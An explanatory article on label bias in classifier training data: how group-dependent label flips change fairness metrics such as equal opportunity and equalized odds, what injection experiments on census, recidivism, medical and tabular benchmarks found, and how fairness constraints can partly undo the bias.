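# Unfair Labels in Training Data: How Errors in One Group's Labels Change Fairness Metrics, and How They Are Found

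## Labels, groups and fairness metrics

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will or will not repay, or posts that do or do not break a site's rules. It learns from records of past cases. Each record has features, such as a person's income or the words of a post, and a label, which is the answer the classifier should learn to give. A label may come from a doctor's diagnosis, a moderator's verdict or a bank's record of a default. In the simplest and most studied setting, the label is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative).

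Some training labels are wrong. Researchers call it label bias when the errors are more frequent for one demographic group than for another, or go in a different direction. A classifier trained on these labels may learn the errors too.

### True labels and observed labels

Training is a search for the rule that disagrees least with the recorded answers. Write xᵢ for the features of record i and ỹᵢ for its observed label, the answer that actually stands in the dataset. The search then looks for the rule f that minimises

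number of records i with f(xᵢ) ≠ ỹᵢ

In practice, programmers replace this raw count with a smoother penalty, such as the logistic loss, because a computer can minimise it more easily (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020, *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*). Neither version uses the true label y, the correct answer for that person. So a rule that reproduced every error in the dataset would score better during training than a rule that gave every correct answer.

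Most classifiers compute a score s, where a higher score means the example is more likely to be positive. A threshold then turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction, ŷ.

*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) traces label bias, which makes ỹ differ from y, to human judgement, to measurement and to the use of one quantity as a stand-in for another. Annotators' prejudices and gaps in knowledge affect the labels they assign. Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, and miss dangerously low oxygen in Black patients at nearly three times the rate in white patients.

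In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that used health costs as its label for health needs. They found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that labels for offensive or abusive language correlated with African American English in two large sets of tweets (0.42 and 0.35). They also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told about its dialect.

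A decision can also prevent the true label from being observed. If a court denies bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) describes the common workaround of recording the decision itself as the outcome. Any prejudice in the decision is then included in the labels used to train the next model.

### Flip rates

With two-valued labels an error can only be a flip, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Two numbers describe the flips in a group g:

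α = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1, g)

β = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, g)

The vertical bar means "among", so α is the share of the group's truly positive examples that the dataset records as negative, and β is the share of its truly negative examples that the dataset records as positive.

Under random noise, every record has the same chance of a flip, whatever its class or group, so α equals β and both are the same in every group. A clerk who mistypes one entry in fifty produces such errors. With class-dependent errors, α and β differ from each other, but each is the same in every group. For example, a laboratory test might miss a disease in 10% of patients who have it and wrongly report it in 1% of those who do not, regardless of who they are. Label bias occurs when α or β differs between groups, as it would if the same test missed the disease in 10% of men and 25% of women.

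It is the flip rates that have to differ, which is a narrower condition than it may sound. If a share p of a group is truly positive (its base rate), the share of wrong labels in the group is

p × α + (1 − p) × β

If α = 20% and β = 0 in two groups, 10% of labels are wrong in a group where half the people are truly positive, and 2% are wrong in a group where a tenth are. Under Li and colleagues' definition, there is no label bias despite this difference, because a true positive is equally likely to be mislabelled in both groups.

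Researchers do not agree on which label flips to study. Brown and Dai (2020) compare earlier models in *Label Bias, Label Shift*. Some models flip only the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, some flip only the privileged group's negative labels to positive, and some do both at the same rate. Brown and Dai's own experiments suggest that the choice matters, because one fairness method was affected more by whether the privileged group's labels were flipped too than by the number of flipped labels.

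### Why researchers add errors on purpose

Studying label bias directly requires each person's observed label, true label and group. Li and colleagues say that datasets with all three are scarce because group membership raises privacy concerns, organisations fear liability, and careful relabelling is expensive. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), writing about production systems at Facebook in *Fairness On The Ground*, observe that fairness researchers often concede that their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. A trusted sample, which is a set of records whose labels somebody has checked, solves part of the problem, but checking costs money and such samples tend to be small.

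Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Choosing the right fairness measure requires knowing what kind of bias the data contain, but a measure is needed to find that out. They tested six measures on data to which they had added no bias, but in which the true rates of positives differed by race. All six showed significant bias.

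Injection is the way out. A researcher takes a dataset, treats its labels as true, flips a chosen share of them in one group and keeps a list of the flips. Now α and β are known exactly. The researcher can train one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones and attribute the difference to the flips, or can hand the altered data to a detection method and mark its answers against the list. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues worked this way on fraud data, setting a flip probability for a particular group and class and then raising it. (An attacker who wants a model to treat a group badly can follow the same recipe, without publishing the list.)

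The method has weak points. The starting labels are only assumed to be correct, and Hinnefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" was itself the output of an earlier model. The errors may also be distributed unrealistically. Wang and colleagues assume that labels flip at random within a group and class, which makes errors as likely in obvious cases as in doubtful ones. In the data Hinnefeld and colleagues used, each person had a score between 0 and 1, and the unbiased label was positive from 0.5 upward. For the biased version, they moved the cutoff to 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people, so a Black person at 0.6 always received a wrong label and one at 0.9 never did. The two schemes could pose quite different problems for a model or a detector even if their average α were the same.

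### Fairness metrics

In this section, A is the group whose labels contain the errors, and B is the comparison group. Each gap below is A's rate minus B's. If a positive prediction is desirable, a negative gap in the first two measures therefore means that A fares worse.

**Demographic parity gap**

P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B)

Demographic parity difference is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. If a lender's model approves 30% of group A and 38% of group B, the difference, A minus B, is −8 percentage points. For more than two groups, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn software toolkit, uses the highest group rate minus the lowest. Many papers call the same idea statistical parity.

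The best-known objections to demographic parity start from the fact that its formula does not include the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would also fail the test if the groups' true repayment rates differed.

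**Equal opportunity gap**

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, B)

Hardt and colleagues proposed this measure as a fix. It compares true positive rates across groups, where a group's rate is the share of its members who would repay that the model approves. A perfect predictor always satisfies the measure because it approves everyone who would repay, whatever their group.

**Equalized odds gap**

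This measure keeps the difference in true positive rates and adds the difference in false positive rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, B)

Equalized odds holds only when both differences are zero, meaning that qualified people are equally likely to be approved in either group, and so are unqualified people. Some papers combine the two differences into a single number, which can hide a disparity. Brown and Dai average the two signed differences, so a true positive rate 10 points lower in A and a false positive rate 10 points higher cancel to zero, even though the model makes more mistakes of both kinds about A. Using the larger of the two absolute differences avoids this cancellation.

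**Predictive parity**

P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, A) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, B)

Predictive parity starts from the model's prediction rather than the true label. It requires the same share of approved people to be qualified in both groups.

**Calibration**

P(y = 1 | s = v, A) = P(y = 1 | s = v, B), for every score v

Calibration requires the same equality at each score separately. If 70% of the people in B with a score of 0.7 are truly positive, then 70% of the people in A with that score should be too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in the two groups.

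Chouldechova also shows that some of these criteria cannot hold together. Let PPV stand for the share of positive predictions that are correct, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and p for the base rate. In any group,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV, as predictive parity requires, and the same TPR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must also differ, unless the predictions contain no false positives. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. This gap would appear even if every label were correct, which is one reason an error gap alone is poor evidence of label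 bias.

All of these measures except demographic parity use y. Analysts seldom have y, so they use ỹ instead. Bakalar and colleagues name equalized odds and calibration as measures that people routinely compute by assuming the recorded labels are correct.

### Detection metrics

Researchers use a separate set of measures to evaluate methods that search for wrong labels. These methods usually give every record a suspicion score and flag the records that score above a cutoff.

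Detection recall = wrong labels flagged / all wrong labels

Detection precision = wrong labels flagged / all labels flagged

A detection method with low recall leaves errors in the data, and one with low precision wastes reviewers' time on labels that are correct. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses 1 − recall, the share of wrong labels that a method misses, because relabelling can only fix the errors that detection finds. The paper also assumes that every wrong label found is then corrected, though it acknowledges that this is often untrue in practice.

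Both measures depend on the cutoff, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When errors are rare, a method can have a high AUROC but low precision. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a method that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones will flag 90 wrong labels and 495 correct ones, a precision of about 15%.

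A detector's AUROC can be higher on injected label errors than on real ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a detector reached an AUROC of 0.995 on random flips injected into CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, but between 0.958 and 0.972 on errors that human annotators had made on the same pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.912. The human errors have no demographic pattern, so these figures do not apply directly to label bias, but they suggest that results on injected flips are somewhat optimistic. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) avoids random flips for this reason and takes its noisy labels from crude labelling rules, whose mistakes are concentrated where the rules conflict or have little coverage.

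### An example population

The worked examples use an invented population of 5,000 people, with 1,000 in group A and 4,000 in group B. In each group, 40% are truly qualified. Research on label bias commonly assumes equal base rates, as Brown and Dai note, and doing so is convenient because equal rates remove the conflict that Chouldechova identified. Real groups often have different base rates, for example of disease.

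The dataset records 100 of A's 400 qualified people as unqualified. All its other labels are correct.

| | People | Truly qualified | Qualified but recorded as unqualified | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 10% |
| Group B | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2% |

In group A, then, α is 25%. In group B it is zero, and β is zero in both.

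## Marking qualified people as unqualified in census and recidivism data

In the example population, some qualified people in group A are wrongly labeled unqualified, and there are no other label errors. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added errors of this kind to seven real datasets and measured how the trained models changed.

### The experiment

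Two of the seven datasets, Adult and COMPAS, are standard in fairness research. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and its label is positive if a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to audit the risk tool, the label is positive if a defendant did not reoffend within two years. The other five datasets cover crime rates in US communities (Crime), employment (Folktables), German loan applications (German), chest X-rays (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). In each dataset the researchers compared a historically disadvantaged group, here called A, with an advantaged group, B. They used Adult twice, once with women as group A and once with unmarried people.

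They then flipped a share α of A's positive labels to negative, setting α to 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% and keeping β at zero. They trained three models on the five tabular datasets: logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability), a random forest and a support vector classifier. For the images, they trained neural networks. No model had a fairness correction or received the group as an input. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

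Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels only in the training and validation sets, so the scores below compare predictions with the original test labels. Those labels may not be true. The paper calls the test sets "unbiased" only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data, and it notes elsewhere that policing patterns bias crime data against Black Americans. The COMPAS results therefore show what happens when more label bias is added to data that may already have some.

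### What the flips did

The table gives true positive rates for logistic regression and, in the last two rows, for the neural networks. The final column gives the AUROC of a separate classifier that predicts a person's group from the other features.

| Dataset and group A | A, α = 0 | A, α = 20% | A, α = 80% | A, α = 100% | B, α = 0 | B, α = 100% | Guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
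| Adult, women | 53% | 40% | 7% | 5% | 61% | 60% | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried | 29% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 65% | 65% | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black | 68% | 55% | 11% | 7% | 85% | 22% | 0.69 |
| Crime, not white | 57% | 50% | 25% | 18% | 90% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Folktables, not white | 79% | 77% | 69% | 66% | 83% | 75% | 0.68 |
| German, 25 or under | 82% | 78% | 60% | 54% | 89% | 79% | 0.79 |
| NIH, women | 44% | 40% | 18% | 3% | 46% | 52% | 1.00 |
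| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 61% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 70% | 70% | 0.89 |

On Adult, the share of high-earning women the model correctly identified fell from about half to one in twenty, while the share for men barely changed. The equal opportunity gap between women and men grew from 8 points to 21 at α = 20% and 55 at α = 100%. The random forest and the support vector classifier gave similar results.

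This was hard to see from accuracy alone. Ceccon and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 on Adult. Women are about a third of the dataset and only 11% of them have a positive label, so they account for roughly 15% of all positives. A model can miss nearly all the women with positive labels and lose about 7 points of overall true positive rate, which lowers balanced accuracy by three or four points.

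On COMPAS, by contrast, balanced accuracy for logistic regression was 0.67 without flips, 0.68 at α = 20%, 0.58 at 80% and 0.55 at 100%. The small rise at 20% is within the noise, but the true positive rate had already dropped by 13 points for Black defendants and 9 for white defendants. The model predicted reoffending more often for both groups, so it misclassified more people who did not reoffend but correctly identified more of those who did, which kept balanced accuracy about the same.

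The fairness gaps on COMPAS are misleading because both groups did worse. The equal opportunity gap was 17 points without flips and 15 at α = 100%, and the demographic parity gap shrank from 26 points to 12. The support vector classifier ended up giving nobody a positive prediction, so both of its gaps were zero and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance.

In the German loan data, by contrast, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.70 (also within the noise) even though the true positive rate for young applicants fell from 82% to 54%. Most applicants in this dataset are good risks, and the original model approved too many of the bad ones. Flipped labels made it stricter, and rejecting more of the bad risks raises balanced accuracy.

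### Why the damage is not proportional to the flips

On Adult, the first labels flipped did more damage than the last. Flipping the first 20% caused 27% of the total fall in women's true positive rate. By 80%, the fall was 96% complete, so the last 20% of flips caused only 4% of it.

A short derivation explains most of this. Take people in group A whose features give them a true chance p of being qualified. A share p of them should have positive labels, and flips remove a share α of those. The remaining 1 − p should have negative labels, and a share β of those become positive. The chance that the dataset records such a person as qualified is therefore

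(1 − α)p + β(1 − p)

A model trained on enough of these records learns this observed chance, because it never sees p. If it accepts people whose observed chance is above 0.5, then rearranging shows that it accepts only people with

p > (0.5 − β) / (1 − α − β)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that this is the most accurate rule on the flipped labels if α + β is below 1. The threshold is 0.5 with true labels, and also whenever α equals β and both are below 0.5, which is why random noise does comparatively little harm. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, treat noise as biasing learning when α and β differ but not, under mild conditions, when they are equal.

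With β = 0, as in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, the bar is 0.5 / (1 − α):

| α | 0 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar for p | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |

The bar rises faster as α grows. Raising α from 0 to 10% adds 0.06, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds 0.17. At α = 50% the bar reaches 1, so nobody in the group can clear it and flipping more labels has no further effect.

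How much harm a given rise does depends on how many people stand between the old bar and the new one. Suppose the 1,000 people in group A are of three kinds:

| True chance p | People | Truly qualified | Observed chance at α = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 55 | 0.075 |

A model trained on true labels accepts the people in the first two rows, including 345 of the 400 who are qualified (86%). When α is 25%, as in group A, the model accepts only the first row, which includes 225 of them (56%). If group B has the same mix of people and no flips, its rate stays at 86% and the equal opportunity gap is −30 points. Accuracy over the whole population of 5,000 falls only from 84% to 83.2%, because the model also stops accepting the 80 unqualified people in the second row.

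In this invented group, the true positive rate falls in steps as α rises. An α below about 17% changes no decisions. From there to about 44% the true positive rate is 56%, and above 44% it is zero. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes the same jump in a simpler model, where each group has just two kinds of people, likely positives and likely negatives. Once flips leave more negative than positive labels among the likely positives, the best classifier on the biased data rejects the whole group. If two-thirds of likely positives are truly positive, this happens when α exceeds 25%.

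Real groups have people at every value of p, so the steps blur into a curve. The measured results broadly fit the formula, with clear harm at 20% and almost all of the harm present by 80%. The published tables have no values between 20% and 80%, so they cannot show whether the drop is steepest just before 50%, as the formula suggests it could be. The formula also predicts a true positive rate of zero above 50%, but logistic regression still found 7% of high-earning women at α = 80%.

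The remaining 7% probably arises because the formula treats each group separately, which assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. The Adult models had to infer gender from other features, so a woman whose record resembles a man's gets a similar score to his. When the group could be inferred almost perfectly from the features, as with marital status, the rate at 80% was 3% for logistic regression and zero for the random forest.

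The formula also assumes that the model estimates the observed chance well and that the flips are random within the group and class. Then flips lower everyone's score without changing anyone's rank within the group, so a different cutoff can correct the resulting errors. Natarajan and colleagues showed that the right cutoff for the observed chance is (1 − α + β) / 2. For group A that is 0.375, so the people in the middle row, who score 0.45, pass again.

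*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, offers some evidence that choosing the cutoff on clean validation labels works in practice, at least for a model that could not tell the affected subgroup apart. The subgroup's true positive rate was 0.916 with clean training labels. After training on biased labels, it was 0.910 with a cutoff chosen on clean validation labels and 0.826 with one chosen on biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues' validation labels were biased too, so tuning on them could not have revealed the problem.

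Choosing the right cutoff requires α and β, or a trusted sample. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose a test that needs less information. An expert picks out cases that are true toss-ups, with p close to 0.5. The observed chance for these cases stays at 0.5 if labels flip equally often in both directions, but shifts if they flip more often in one direction. For group A, it shifts to 0.375. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are difficult to find.

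### When the flips follow a feature

Labelling errors caused by prejudice or carelessness are rarely random within a group. A loan officer might distrust applicants from one district, or a clinic might miss a disease mainly in younger women. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) lets the flip rates depend on the features, so that α becomes α(x) and β becomes β(x). The formula for the bar still holds, but the bar now varies with a person's features.

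Suppose group A's 100 wrong labels all belong to people from one district, where a quarter of the group lives, with the same mix of chances as elsewhere. Every qualified group A member in the district has a negative label, so α is 100% there and zero in the rest of the group. If the model's inputs include where people live, it can learn to reject all group A applicants from this district. The group's true positive rate then falls from 86% to 65%, and the entire loss is among people from that district.

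That is a smaller fall than the 30 points that random flips caused at the same overall α. At lower rates, random flips do less damage than flips confined to one district. If only 10% of the group's qualified people were flipped at random, no decision in the invented group would change. If the flips were instead confined to a district with a tenth of the group, everyone there would still be rejected, and the true positive rate would fall to about 78%. When flips follow a feature perfectly, the damage is proportional to their number, so even a few do some harm.

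*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that classifiers tolerate evenly spread noise up to a tipping point, but lose this tolerance when the noise is concentrated in one part of the data. Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random among A's positives, so their results at α = 20% may understate the effect of the same number of patterned errors.

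### Missing people and revealing features

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether models become unfair when the training data contains too few people from the disadvantaged group, a common explanation for unfairness. They removed 20%, 80% or all of group A from the training sets of the same datasets, which made surprisingly little difference. On Folktables, the equal opportunity gap stayed at 5 points throughout. On Adult, it rose from 8 points to 9 when they removed 80% of the women, and reached 21 only when they removed all of them, the same gap that flipping 20% of women's positive labels had produced.

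How missing data compares with flipped labels depends on who is missing. Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of their label, which leaves the proportion of positives among similar people unchanged, so the classifier's bar for accepting them stays the same. Blum and Stangl studied datasets missing only the group's positive examples. This raises the bar and, like flipped labels, can make a classifier reject the whole group. A dataset that lacks successful women because few were ever hired, for example, is closer to Blum and Stangl's case.

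Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, with even a weak label bias, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training may be better than including it. At α = 20%, removing group A narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the changes were no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest change was for unmarried people in Adult, where removing them narrowed the gap by 13 points. However, removing them narrowed it by 7 points even when no labels were flipped. The evidence for this suggestion is weak, and the researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When carefully labelled data is scarce, they recommend using it for testing before using any for training.

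Features that reveal the group, called proxies, matter much more. The four comparisons in which a classifier could guess the group best, with an AUROC above 0.9, also had the widest gaps at α = 100%. To check that proxies were responsible, the researchers removed the most revealing features one at a time and repeated the flips. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the work, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues show that cutting Adult from 13 features to 5 lowered the AUROC for guessing gender from 0.93 to 0.56, and the gap then grew much more slowly as α rose.

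Narrowing the gap between groups can still leave harm, however, because when a model cannot tell the groups apart, the flipped labels in A raise the threshold for everyone. The size of the increase depends on A's share of all positives. Based on the group sizes that Ceccon and colleagues report, flipping all of A's positives removes about 10% of the positive labels in Folktables and 34% in COMPAS. The true probability of being positive that a person needs for a positive prediction would then rise from 0.5 to about 0.56 on Folktables and 0.76 on COMPAS. This would explain why performance barely suffered on Folktables but collapsed for both groups on COMPAS, although the proxies were equally weak in both datasets. Removing proxies spreads the harm across both groups, and this makes it mild only when group A is small.

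### The data bias profile

An organisation with a suspect dataset rarely has a trusted sample to test it against, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of three numbers that anyone can compute from the dataset itself. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the records, which measures underrepresentation. Another is the AUROC for predicting which group a record belongs to, which indicates whether other features act as proxies for the group.

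The number for label bias, which they call separation difference, takes more work. The analyst trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to rank the rest, then checks the ranking against the observed labels in two ways:

- **Within groups:** how often a positive in B ranks above a negative in B, minus the same figure for A.
- **Across groups:** how often a positive in B ranks above a negative in A, minus how often a positive in A ranks above a negative in B.

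Separation difference is the average of the two. Changing labels from qualified to unqualified should raise it, because a qualified person with a changed label still looks qualified and so ranks high among those labeled unqualified in the group.

In tests with injected errors, each measure responded mainly to its own kind of bias. Separation difference rose with α on nearly every dataset, while the other two measures stayed flat. The exception was COMPAS, where the rise was barely noticeable. This matters because the flipped labels reduced balanced accuracy most on COMPAS, and the fairness gaps did not show this damage either.

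The profile has no thresholds, so it can show that one dataset looks worse than another but not that either has a problem. A high separation difference may also arise without label bias, if one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the recorded features. Ceccon and colleagues accept that the data alone may not be enough to tell the two causes apart. They advise practitioners to collect several target labels for the same people and choose among them with help from experts in the field.

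## Twenty-two models trained on labels corrupted in one subgroup

Ceccon and colleagues used three standard models on their tabular data, none designed to handle wrong labels. A better model might be less affected by them. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) compares 22 models, including several designed to tolerate label errors or to treat groups equally.

### How the benchmark corrupts labels

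The 15 datasets come from an earlier collection, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation. The smallest has 2,220 loan records and the largest has about 4 million records on public health insurance.

In each dataset the researchers picked one subgroup, containing 19% to 33% of the training records. Race defines the subgroup in five datasets. Age, poverty, veteran status or unanswered survey questions define it in six more. The other four use features such as a high heart rate or missed loan payments, so the fairness gaps in those datasets are not between demographic groups in the usual sense.

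Jackson and colleagues then compared random noise, at rates from 5% to 50%, with what they call biased noise, which flips labels only inside the subgroup, at a rate of 30%, and mainly in one direction. Because everyone else's labels stay as they were, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is much lower:

share of all labels flipped = subgroup's share of records × 30%

The subgroup makes up 23.4% of the records in the unemployment data, so 7% of all labels are wrong. Across the 15 datasets, the share of wrong labels ranges from 5.7% to 10%.

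Even 7% may be too high, because the formula assumes that 30% of all the subgroup's labels are wrong, while the paper describes flipping only positive labels among poor people in its hypertension data. If the 30% applies only to those positive labels, roughly 3% to 5% of that dataset's labels are wrong instead of 7.5%, which would make the comparison with random noise even more lopsided.

In 11 of the 15 datasets, most flips are from negative to positive. These are β errors, the opposite of the α errors that Ceccon and colleagues injected, and the difference matters when fairness constraints are applied.

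### Random noise and biased noise compared

The table shows the effect of random noise on five of the models, averaged over datasets. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive records above negative ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 10–20% flipped | Accuracy, 30–40% flipped | AUROC, no flips | AUROC, 30–40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT (boosted trees with a noise-tolerant loss) | 85.4% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
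| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| FT Transformer | 85.1% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ResNet (neural network) | 83.8% | 83.4% | 82.0% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Robust-GBDT was more accurate with a third of its labels flipped than the support vector machine was with none flipped. The best models showed no statistically significant fall in accuracy with up to 40% noise, although a test on 15 very different datasets could easily miss a modest fall. AUROC fell further than accuracy. CatBoost, for example, lost 1.5 points of accuracy but 5 points of AUROC.

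Biased noise did far more damage per flipped label than random noise. Biased noise in about 7% of all labels lowered ResNet's AUROC by 4.4% on average, while random noise had to reach 30–40% to cause a similar drop. When Jackson and colleagues matched the overall noise rates on the hypertension data, CatBoost's accuracy also fell more steeply under biased noise.

Random and biased noise differed even more in their effects on fairness. Random noise widened the gaps in some datasets and narrowed them slightly in others. On data about colleges, 30% random noise nearly doubled a support vector machine's equalized odds gap, from 0.065 to 0.124. Biased noise made fairness worse in almost every case. The equal opportunity gap grew by 0.216 on average, or about 22 percentage points, and the equalized odds gap grew by up to 0.348, depending on the model. Much of this happened because biased noise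 shifts the decision bar for only one group.

### When accuracy and fairness come apart

In the unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97% whatever the researchers did to the labels, but the fairness gaps changed. Under biased noise, the equal opportunity gap reached 0.35 to 0.69 for ResNet and logistic regression, except for one logistic regression at 0.79. Label Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on whichever combination of group and label the model handles worst, had the worst result. Its gaps rose by about 0.9 from close to zero.

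Accuracy could hardly have revealed this. Only about 3.4% of the people in the data are unemployed, so a model that predicted everyone was employed would be right nearly 97% of the time. If the targeted racial group has the same unemployment rate as everyone else, its unemployed members make up about 0.8% of the records, and changing the prediction for every one of them would move accuracy by less than one percentage point.

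For the same reason, the near-perfect fairness of the two transformer models on the original labels is somewhat suspect. A model that predicts unemployment for almost nobody has almost no gap in true positive rates.

The paper also reports a 700% rise in unfairness on this dataset, but it is inconsistent about the cause. The abstract attributes the rise, in a neural network's predictive parity gap, to biased noise. The detailed results attribute a rise of "up to 700%" to correlated noise, a separate experiment that flips labels only for people who meet two conditions at once, such as race and migration status. Both could be true, but when a gap starts near zero, even a small increase is a large percentage rise, so the absolute gaps above are a better guide.

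The pattern was reversed in data on deaths in intensive care, where ResNet's AUROC dropped sharply while its fairness gaps stayed fairly stable. Jackson and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that the dataset is so small, with roughly 500 deaths among 7,116 patients, that flipped labels worsen the model's ranking of patients generally. If the model predicts death for few patients in either age group, the gap between the groups has little room to grow. As with COMPAS, stable gaps therefore do not prove that a model is unharmed by flipped labels.

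### Boosting, transformers and fairness-aware models

Boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It is usually the strongest approach for tabular data and was the most dependable under random noise. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight each feature separately for each record.

Under biased noise, the transformers did better. FT Transformer's best version had a higher AUROC than XGBoost, the most robust boosting model, on 10 of 13 datasets, and its average loss was a third smaller. But its performance depended heavily on its settings, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across training runs was 6.2%, against 2.0% for XGBoost. Someone choosing settings using biased validation labels might not find the best version. The researchers suggest that attention gives less weight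 to corrupted inputs, while boosting keeps fitting the errors, but they did not test this.

Three fairness-aware models add a fairness constraint to LightGBM, another boosting program. FairEG uses exponentiated gradient, which retrains the model repeatedly, raises the penalty on any remaining unfairness, and returns a random mixture of the resulting models. FairGS tries a grid of penalties and keeps one model. FairRS picks the penalties at random.

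FairEG was the steadiest, losing 0.3% to 0.8% of its accuracy under biased noise. However, its AUROC was about 24% below CatBoost's before any labels were flipped. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since a mixture of yes-or-no classifiers produces coarse scores. FairGS with an equalized odds constraint did much worse, with its equal opportunity gap growing by 169%. For FairRS, some gaps more than tripled. The researchers specified which feature the noise followed when they set up these models, but real users seldom know this. When the constraint covered a different attribute from the corrupted one, it did not repair the damage.

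Constraints on demographic parity held up better than constraints on equalized odds. This is expected, because demographic parity does not use the labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the constraint.

### When a constraint undoes the bias

A fairness constraint changes what training searches for. The program no longer takes the rule with the fewest errors overall, but the one with the fewest errors among rules whose fairness gap is within some tolerance δ. For equal opportunity, the condition is

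|P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 1, A) − P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 1, B)| ≤ δ

Whether this helps depends on how closely the rate among people recorded as positive matches the rate among people who truly are. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the relation for each group:

observed TPR = w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR

Here w is the share of the group's recorded positives that are truly positive. If the only errors are qualified people recorded as unqualified, every remaining positive label is correct and w is 1. There are then too few recorded positives, but they are still a random sample of the true ones, so the observed rate used in the constraint equals the true rate.

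Blum and Stangl used this to prove that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from biased labels. The invented groups show how. With α at 25% in A, an unconstrained model accepts the middle row (people with a true chance of 0.6) only in B, which is four times A's size. An equal opportunity constraint forces it to treat the row alike in both groups:

| Decision on the middle row | Extra training errors in A | Extra training errors in B |
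|---|---|---|
| Accept in both groups | 20 | 0 |
| Reject in both groups | 0 | 160 |

The correct labels in B outweigh the biased ones in A, so accepting the middle row gives a lower training error. The model therefore accepts that row in A too, and A's true positive rate returns from 56% to 86%.

The constraint can also lower B's true positive rate. If A had 4,000 people and B had 1,000, accepting would add 80 errors and rejecting only 40. B's true positive rate would then fall to 56%, and the gap would still be zero.

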